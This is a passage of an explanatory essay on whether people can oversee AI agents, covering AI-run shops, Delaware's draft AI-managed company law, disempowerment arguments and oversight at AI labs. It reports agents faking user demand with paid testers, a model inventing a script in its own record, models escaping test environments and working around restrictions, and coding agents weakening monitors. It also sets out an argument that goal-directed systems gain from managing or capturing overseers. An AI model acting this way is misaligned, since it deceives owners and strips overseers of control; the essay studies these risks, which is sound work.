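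The same worker once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, and the worker bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop, according to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. Luna had a manager's formal authority but could do little to enforce an order on the spot.

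Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to find its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning, according to *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Andon Labs staff replied that they had already spoken to the worker several times without success, and Luna then recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out in July.

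As a safeguard for the worker, this was a good use of a veto. Dismissals are rare and hard to undo, and waiting a day for a review does a shop almost no harm. The reviewers also had their own information, so they didn't have to rely on Luna's incomplete record of the lateness. An owner who saw only that record would have thought the worker was late about a quarter of the time.

The dismissal case was a much weaker test of whether people can check an AI manager's decisions. Andon Labs had raised the question of dismissal and supplied the fact that turned a warning into a recommendation to dismiss. Its reviewers were judging a proposal they had largely prompted, so their approval is not surprising.

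The veto also didn't help during the months when Luna did nothing, because Luna had proposed no action that anyone could refuse. Meanwhile, customers were finding the shop closed. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. When an agent neglects something, the owner has to notice it herself and give a new order, which takes more attention than waiting for proposals.

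Luna then made the opposite mistake. Andon Labs thought Luna was too quick to recommend a replacement who had missed the first interview and was possibly underqualified.

### The money so far

Andon Market has not made a profit. Its account held $100,000 in March 2026 and $61,186 five months later, an average fall of nearly $7,800 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would last about eight months, but the lease runs for three years. When SFGATE's reporter visited in September, the balance was about $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

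These figures are easier to trust than anything Luna writes about itself, but they don't show what caused the losses. Part of the money went on painters, furniture and other opening costs, and many new shops lose money in their first year. Petersson thought lenient management and poor business judgement might both have contributed. An owner could not tell from the balance alone whether to replace Luna, choose different stock or wait.

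Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. The inspection was a useful outside check on how the business treats its workers, but it did not test whether the agent was pursuing the owner's goals. Petersson admitted that shops and cafés were messier for AI than vending machines, which he thought people could no longer run much better than AI.

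### Twenty-four hours to grow

Bottleneck Labs gave its agent a vaguer goal and far fewer limits. The agent, Saul, ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and had a computer with full administrator access, an email address, $350 and a working iPhone app called GutCheck. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* gives the prompt as "Grow this business as much as possible, now." An unsigned summary, *GPT 5.6 Sol Fails to Autonomously Run a Business in 24-Hour Experiment*, says the prompt strongly favoured short-term growth and spending.

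Saul began sensibly by checking the app's cash, revenue, users and subscriptions, and making several legitimate changes to the code. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Bot detectors kept it from posting on sites such as Reddit, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements from Apple or Meta.

As the deadline approached, Saul bought a $99.50 campaign from an app-testing service. It asked for 50 testers to raise the number of users, and set up the campaign to encourage them to pay for the app. So Saul was spending the company's money to make it look as if people wanted the product. It also sent many emails to people who had signed up to try early versions. In the last 12 hours it changed the app's price six times, starting with an offer of $4.99 a year and ending by making it free.

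By the end, GutCheck had gone from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The cash balance had fallen to $250.50, a drop equal to the price of the tester campaign. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, which is more than Saul's starting cash, so it must include other costs.

The word "grow" left Saul to decide what should grow. Making the app free was a reasonable way to attract users but had no hope of earning money, and the prompt allowed either aim. It did not rule out fake demand either. Most of the limits that stopped Saul were set by other companies. When those limits kept it from posting on public sites, it turned to email, where nothing blocked it. A person who knew the business could have closed that route by capping daily emails.

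Saul did ask for permission before trying to promote the app on the website of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. It emailed the founder, who agreed. When a bot check blocked Saul, he also agreed to post the message himself.

Saul and Luna ran on different models, Saul for one day and Luna for months, and Bottleneck Labs ran the trial only once. The results therefore do not establish that a growth target makes agents deceitful and a profit target makes them soft. But Saul's owners learned of the fake testers by examining its messages and actions, and would have missed them if they had seen only a report of rising user numbers.

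### Owners who could have run the shop

All these owners understood the work they had handed over. Anyone at Anthropic could tell that a tungsten cube should not sell for less than it cost, and Andon Labs could have hired a shop manager. They could also stop at any time without harming anyone much. The trials tested fairly weak agents under owners who were unusually well placed to judge and stop them. An owner who depends on an agent she doesn't understand would have a harder time controlling it, even if it made fewer mistakes.

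The customers were unusual too. Many worked for AI companies or newspapers and were trying to make the agents fail, so the trials probably exaggerate how often an ordinary shop would be shown a forged board resolution. But the reporters were doing it for fun, and a business that gave away a games console because of a forged document would soon attract professional fraudsters.

The companies reporting these results also have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic develops Claude. *Andon Labs*, a profile by the start-up's investor Y Combinator, describes its business as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September 2026 Andon Labs released Pion, an agent meant to run any company, and Barmann sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to promote the firm. These interests are a stronger reason to doubt Petersson's claim about how well the vending machines now do than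 to doubt the reported failures, which are embarrassing even when they bring publicity.

Better models should make fewer of the mistakes in these trials, and Anthropic's second phase already showed some improvement. But Anthropic noticed that its staff gradually stopped testing Claudius, because an AI-run shop in the office had come to seem normal. The same staff had caught the onion contract and the illegal wage. The Army's Patriot crews had also relaxed after watching their software get things right for weeks.

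Andon Labs expects to lose some of its present safeguards. When it opened the market, it promised that "for now" nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone. Blooloop, a trade news site, quotes the company's prediction that people "will not be able to stay in the loop" and that such guarantees will become "intractable". The company can review every dismissal while it has only a handful of workers, but if it ran a thousand shops, it would have to decide whether to pay enough people to keep reviewing them all.

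## Draft laws for companies managed by AI

Delaware officials want to test a kind of company whose legal manager is an AI agent. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in the state, so its company law matters far beyond its borders. In June 2026, a state committee drafted a law that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects that to happen next year.

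The plan began with a resolution and still needed legislation. The Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) called the resolution a "pathway". According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company because of the "human touches" in existing rules. The draft removes some of them.

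### The one member of an AIC

Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), each AIC has exactly one owner, called its "member". The member files a statement of purpose describing the business and its scope in reasonable detail, and may change the statement at any time. An AI agent manages the company without routine human supervision.

The statement of purpose is closer to a constraint than an objective. "Delivering parcels in Delaware" limits the agent to one business, but doesn't specify whether it should aim for speed, low prices or decent treatment of drivers. The member could put those aims in the operating agreement, an internal document that the agent must follow.

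A member can be an individual or a Delaware company or trust. At first, though, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised test in which the state waives some of its rules. Only an "entity" may apply, and the draft defines that word to exclude individuals, so every AIC in the test would belong to another organization. That organization would have to name a person as its contact, but the draft doesn't require this person to understand the business. It does require the registered agent, who accepts legal papers for the AIC, to have somebody generally present at a Delaware office during business hours.

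The draft bars one AIC from being the member of another. It does not expressly stop an ordinary company owned by one AIC from owning a second, although the officials who approve applications could refuse.

The member may read any record the AIC keeps, retrain or replace the agent, and dissolve the company at any time. Whether the member could veto a single decision is less clear. The operating agreement might require the member's signature on contracts above a certain sum, but the draft does not let the agreement change the section that puts the agent in charge of the business. A court might have to decide whether such a clause is valid.

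After dismissing the agent, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. The owner of the parcel company could not do that for even a day. She would need a second agent ready before dismissing the first, and she would have to choose it without being able to judge its work.

The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, much as directors owe them to a corporation. Boeing's shareholders could sue its directors for failing to oversee safety, but only the member may sue in an AIC's name, so the member would have to sue itself to enforce these duties. If the member is a corporation, its shareholders might be able to sue its directors instead.

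### Limits on business and money

An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware's reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said "fair enough", but he did not believe a company would do that in practice.

The definitions set a much tighter limit by allowing an AIC to offer its service during the test only to "counterparties", which must also be entities. Read literally, this would let an AIC supply a hotel but not a passer-by, so Luna's shop could not take part. An AIC could still harm people outside the deal, for example if its van hit a cyclist.

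Applicants may ask for exemptions from other Delaware rules. The agency that enforces a rule can refuse, and its refusal is binding. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. Two members of the committee behind the draft, including its chair, Patrick Callahan, told Spotlight Delaware that they could not predict which exemptions companies would want.

The AIC's assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC that owed $400,000 would need more than $500,000 in assets. The draft leaves the minimum to the secretary of state and makes insurance optional.

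Suppose this company has $600,000 in assets when its van causes $5 million of harm. Under the draft, the member isn't liable for the company's debts merely because it is the member. But the member must add money as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. After a $5 million judgment, the AIC would be short by $4.9 million, so on a literal reading the member would have to pay for nearly all the harm. Zeberkiewicz says the draft is meant to protect owners from liability for the AI's actions, so he probably did not intend this. A revised draft should state whether the member has to cover such a judgment, because the answer greatly affects the member's reasons to supervise the agent.

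The member loses its protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it allows business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. The "should have known" standard gives the member some reason to check what the AIC does, but little business falls outside a broad statement of purpose. Another provision presumes that the AIC knows whatever its agent knows and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. This would help an injured person prove a case against the company, but the person still might not collect damages.

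### Who could stop an AIC

The secretary of state, or someone she chooses, would administer the test. The administrator could suspend it immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the owner had broken the law, gone beyond the approved application or harmed the state's interests, or was about to. This veto is strong because the administrator wouldn't have to find the fault in the software first. Stopping the test should also be fairly easy, because the AIC must warn its customers that the test may end early and the applicant must file a plan for winding down the AIC.

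Someone still has to switch the agent off. Applicants must swear that they have the technical ability to do it, but the draft doesn't require anyone to test this.

| Lever | Who holds it | What the holder would have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Set or change the purpose | The member | Every record the AIC keeps |
| Retrain, replace or dismiss the agent | The member | The same records, and any tests it runs |
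| Refuse an exemption from a rule | The agency that enforces the rule | The application and its own experience |
| Suspend the test | The secretary of state, then a committee she chairs | Reports, records on request and customers' complaints |
| Dissolve the AIC | The member, the secretary of state, or a court | The member's records, the state's information, or evidence from a creditor or official |

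The agent must document every action in a signed record, which covers everything it receives and produces. For a busy company, this would give the member more information than anyone could read. The agent would also write much of the record, and its account could be wrong. One of Andon Labs' vending agents, for example, described a purchasing script that did not exist. Messages from customers and banks would be better evidence if the member obtained them directly.

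The state would rely heavily on information from the owner it was supervising. The draft calls for periodic reports but does not specify their content or frequency. Customers would be a useful second source, because the AIC must tell them how to complain to the state.

Under the draft, before approving a test, the committee must decide whether the owner's application demonstrates "an adequate understanding of the innovation" and a sufficient plan to monitor and terminate it. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and the draft does not require it to check again after the owner retrains the agent.

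The public would learn much less. Anyone could look up an AIC's name, member and purpose, but the records that companies give the sandbox officials would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee may publish results during the test and must publish a final report within six months of the test's end. That report could come too late for lawmakers deciding whether to extend the law, which expires after 36 months. The sandbox lasts 30 months and can start up to six months after the law passes. If it starts as late as possible, it would end when the law expires, and the report might not be published until six months later.

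### Comer's letter

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. Comer's committee announced an investigation into the plan's "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. His main objection was that human owners could escape liability for reckless or harmful acts by their AI. He also feared that little-known interests were seeking rules that would shut out competitors, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Ars Technica report.

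He asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do about AI. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the state replied that the governor's office was reviewing the letter.

Callahan, a Delaware official, had argued that businesses were already using AI agents with no clear party to hold accountable when something went wrong. A registered company would give injured people somebody to sue. This argument is strongest for agents whose owners are hard to find, because customers can already sue a known company that uses an agent.

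Like an ordinary limited liability company, an AIC would protect its owners, but it would have to hold a minimum amount of capital, which Delaware doesn't require of ordinary limited liability companies. In return, the draft blocks claims that treat an AIC as merely its owner's instrument or agent, provided it had enough capital at the time. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the protection seemed excessive and that its supporters had not developed their justification enough.

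Comer's suspicion about influence is harder to judge. Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, set out the proposal in *Fortune*. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that Patibanda-Sanchez would also run the programme. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for it.

The state has its own financial motive. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". The annual tax on an AIC would be $1,000, so 20,000 of them would add only about 1% to that income. Delaware may care more about remaining the place where companies want to register.

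### Argentina's company without people

In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that the bill would allow a "non-human corporation" operated by AI agents or robots. People could own shares in it, but it would not need human shareholders.

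Milei argued that companies run by AI could not exist without limited liability. He cited a 2023 American case in which a court found that a group governing itself through blockchain software could count as a general partnership. General partners are usually personally liable for the business's debts, which would deter most people from investing in an agent they can't predict.

Any human shareholders of an Argentine company could choose which corporate governance law applied to it, so their right to inspect its records or dismiss its agent might depend on that choice. The company would have to disclose its ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or profit from it. From this disclosure, an official would know whom to ask about the company but not what the agent was doing.

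A company with no human shareholders, even indirect ones, might have nobody to disclose, and no person inside it would have the right to change its goal or shut it down. Courts and creditors could still act against it, but they usually hear of a problem only after it has hurt someone. Inspectors would be unlikely to hear of it sooner, because Milei's wider plan includes leaving AI unregulated. Delaware's draft would at least dissolve an AIC that has no member.

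### If companies stop needing people

People might still lose control even if lawmakers fixed the gaps in both drafts and gave every AI-run company an informed human owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why. It argues that firms and states have served people partly because voters, customers and courts forced them to, and partly because they needed people's work and cooperation.

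A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. A commander whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has a reason to bargain with the crowd. If AI systems do the work and the policing, those reasons weaken, even if everyone keeps the same legal rights.

The rights could then weaken too. A company that earns more with fewer people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to restrain the next company. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and every step may look sensible to whoever takes it. An AIC is a small-scale example of this process. Luna's clerk could ignore an order to leave the shop floor, but a company with no employees has nobody inside who can refuse an order or report a fraud.

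Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes that AI becomes good and cheap enough to replace people in nearly all the work that institutions depend on, and that competition rewards the organizations that replace them. It also assumes that institutions treated people well in large part because people were useful, and that laws and elections cannot make up for the loss of that usefulness.

The last two assumptions are the most doubtful. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, though pensioners vote and have working children. States funded by oil are a closer comparison, because they need less of their citizens' labour and tax. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and little political power, which fits the argument. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions and still needed its people to work.

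Delaware already gets a third of its revenue from companies, most of which do little in the state beyond registering there. Its residents still have their votes, but the state also has a reason to write company law that pleases the people who choose where to register. It would have the same reason if AI agents made that choice.

### A system that gains from fewer refusals

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes pressure on whole societies. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) finds a similar pressure inside a single AI system. If overseers might stop the system before it reaches its goal, it can expect to achieve less of that goal. Other things being equal, the system therefore gains from making them less inclined to stop it, whatever the goal is.

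A system whose goal is human welfare has no reason to kill its overseers, but it could still manage them, for example by making itself indispensable or by presenting each decision so that refusal looks foolish. The overseers might live very well. They would keep their veto but seldom use it, a result Clark describes as human authority "intact in form and idle in force".

A simplified version of the calculation shows why caring about people might not prevent this. Suppose a system tries to maximize the total welfare of W people, each of whom can have at most one unit, and V of them hold the veto. Capturing the overseers destroys all of their own welfare, which costs V units. It also lets the system achieve an extra fraction r of its goal, worth rW. Capture pays if

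rW > V, or r > V/W.

With a million people and ten overseers, V/W is 0.001%. If the risk of a veto kept the system from achieving 1% of its goal, capturing the overseers would gain it 10,000 units and lose it ten. At least 10,000 people would have to hold the veto for the system's concern for welfare alone to deter capture. This calculation leaves out the effort of capturing the overseers and the chance of getting caught, either of which could make the attempt not worthwhile.

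Clark's argument applies only to a system that pursues a goal consistently, regards that goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected, either as evidence about what its goal should be or as a way of catching its own mistakes. The welfare calculation also assumes that the goal adds up everyone's welfare and that capture harms only the overseers. Clark accepts that nobody knows how common such systems are, and that a system unsure of its objective may prefer to defer to people. Clark shows that the incentive exists but does not predict how strong it will be or whether a system will act on it.

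In practice, an AIC's member will find it hard to tell good work from manipulation, because an agent that makes excellent proposals will also receive fewer refusals. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves nearly everything even without manipulation.

### The "normal technology" reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect people to remain in control through fairly ordinary means. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. A new AI method may appear suddenly, but organizations take much longer to turn it into products, learn to use them and change their rules.

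Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without understanding or approving every step. Engineers can limit what a system can access, monitor it, build in automatic stops and audit its results. As machines took over manual work, many people moved into operating and supervising the machines, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. They think companies will have commercial reasons to pay for this, because a badly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. Where those reasons are not enough, they think regulation can help.

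The two updated their position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on its capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Because they think existing institutions will not be enough, they urge reform and more work on society's ability to withstand harm.

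This reply also makes assumptions. It assumes that supervised AI will stay competitive with unsupervised AI, or that the law will stop the unsupervised kind from taking its customers. It also assumes that institutions will still want to keep people in control while they adapt. Delaware supports the point about pace, since the state will have spent more than a year on a plan before anyone introduces a bill. But it has spent that time working out how to remove people from a job that company law had left to them.

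### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect AI to do much more of the work inside companies, but they disagree about what happens to firms that keep paying people to check that work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, such firms should stay competitive in most industries because they avoid costly failures. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that these firms will lose customers to firms that check less, except where the law prevents it.

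The two sides should also expect different responses to accidents. On the "normal technology" view, a serious failure at an AI-run company would usually lead to tighter rules, as the door plug accident led the FAA to cap Boeing's production. On the other view, governments would find it harder to tighten rules as they came to depend on such companies for revenue and services. A single failure to act would be weak evidence for this second view, since governments sometimes fail to act for other reasons. A pattern over many years would be better evidence, but by then it might be difficult to reverse.

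Clark's argument is easier to test within one company. Suppose an AIC's member refuses 10% of its agent's proposals in the first year and 1% in the third. Each year, an outsider could add some bad proposals to the real ones, much as Boeing's staff planted objects in aircraft. If the member still catches as many of the planted proposals in the third year, the agent's own proposals have probably improved. If it catches far fewer, its veto has weakened, though the test wouldn't show whether the agent caused this or the member became bored. Delaware's sandbox would be a reasonable place to try this test, but the draft doesn't require anyone to record how often members refuse.

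## AI laboratories: directing research that models increasingly do

Anthropic and OpenAI use their AI models for a growing share of the research on their next models. Both companies still employ people who could do much of this work themselves, so they are better placed to direct it than the owner of the parcel company is to direct his or her business. That advantage may not last, because the models keep improving and the companies plan to hand more of the research to them.

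### How much of the research models do

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by the news site Infobae, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. But an engineer who tells Claude exactly what to write has done most of the thinking, so neither figure is evidence of who directed the research.

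Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, tracks how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. It reports that Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index weights tasks by human working time, so longer tasks count for more. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so Anthropic relies partly on Claude's own account of how much work it did.

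OpenAI asks whether its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

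| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated. If they learn which jobs agents do well and hand over only those, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome, which may be the tasks where a supervisor most needs help.

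### What people still decide

People at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote up to August was high-level planning, which includes deciding where to put computing power. The Rundown AI describes Claude diagnosing a broken data pipeline at Anthropic, repairing it, testing the repair and then asking an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer can veto the deployment and probably knows enough to make that decision.

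Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. People usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to direct work they don't understand, although the comparison can't show that expertise caused the difference.

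Models are also starting to help decide what research to do, as well as carrying it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions when someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. OpenAI staff credited people with a sample of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

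People may also lose the skills they need to check the models' work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours. That team now has more time for other improvements, but its newer researchers have fewer chances to learn from colleagues how experiments fail. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, some already worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude.

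### Thirty-five seconds to stop a model

In July 2026, a research model at OpenAI escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its procedures in August. Monitoring software was to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff had to pause the run if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports.

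On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. The company's kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap in two independent places.

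OpenAI then built a central system called Control Room, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Control Room stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Like the kill functions that European trading firms must have, it does not require anyone to find the fault first. It operates on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If Control Room breaks down, output from the most advanced models stops too, which is safer than letting them continue unsupervised.

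The 35 seconds are counted only from the order, however. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before anyone looked at the alert, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI no longer waits for a person to act on the clearest violations. If its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A machine can enforce that limit without working out what the model was trying to do. A model that falsifies an experiment would be harder to catch this way, because somebody would first have to recognize that the result was false.

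The pause did not harm OpenAI's customers, since ChatGPT kept running, as Beijing Business Today noted in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But OpenAI lost time to its rivals, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure to weaken human control. OpenAI still decided to abandon the run in which the agent had escaped and start a new one with more measures against escapes. Training had already penalized them, so adding the rule to the model's objective had not been enough to make the model follow it.

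### Reviews before wider use

OpenAI divides a model's development and use into three stages, and the model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next. In the research stage, it works in isolation. Next, staff use it for real work, where it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Finally, the company releases it to the public. The reviews examine the safeguards as well as the model, because a safeguard that suits an isolated model may be useless once the model can edit the company's software.

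OpenAI also wants to require written evidence before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal to work towards, since each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. An internal advisory group may check decisions at each stage, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee faces the same difficulty as Boeing's directors if most of its evidence comes from the staff whose work it reviews.

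A limit on one model can also shift work to others. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure computers. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total computing power for reinforcement learning, and that this total fell by only about 2%.

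Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed wider limits, under which each laboratory would commit not to pass a certain level of ability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One of his measures of ability is pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply. He likes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

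Loss is an exact number, but it is a proxy for what worries the laboratories. It covers only the first stage of training. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, and improving this stage doesn't change the first-stage loss. A laboratory could therefore stay within a loss limit and still produce a much more capable research agent.

### Models that worked around a limit

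On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a model sent false information to a police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

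Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed three earlier incidents in which a model got out of a badly configured test environment. Beijing Business Today reports that two affected companies had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

Incidents this rare are hard to find by sampling. If each of the three involved a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of them. The companies therefore need software that examines every run, and OpenAI says its monitors now cover all output from its most advanced models during research.

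Overseers therefore have to protect the monitors too. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. EconoTimes does not suggest that they did so to escape notice, and an agent tidying up code could do it by accident. But the owner of an AI-run company would have the same problem if her agents could edit the software that monitored them, so she would want to keep that software on a system they could not change.

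### What resident assessors can publish

Anthropic let six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

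OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought that help from AI explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment to separate this from other causes.

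Readers could not check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

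This is much better than a company's own summary, because readers know that an outsider saw the evidence and where the gaps are. METR accepts no payment for the work, but it depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models. It also reviewed the evidence by invitation, whereas a bank examiner can rely on a law that obliges the bank to open its books. METR saw the redacted evidence, but noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

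### Letting two models argue

An assessor who can see everything may still be unable to judge research by a more capable system. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for dealing with this problem. Two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge.

Suppose one model defends a claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge can check any one step but not all of them. If the other model is equally capable, it can find a false step and point to it, so the judge has to check only that one. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could in theory settle far harder problems this way than by checking one expert's proof.

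In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that the honest one knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. If the honest debater has to guess which of 1,000 steps is false, the judge will see the false one 0.1% of the time.

Early experiments were encouraging when the judge mainly lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote passages, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

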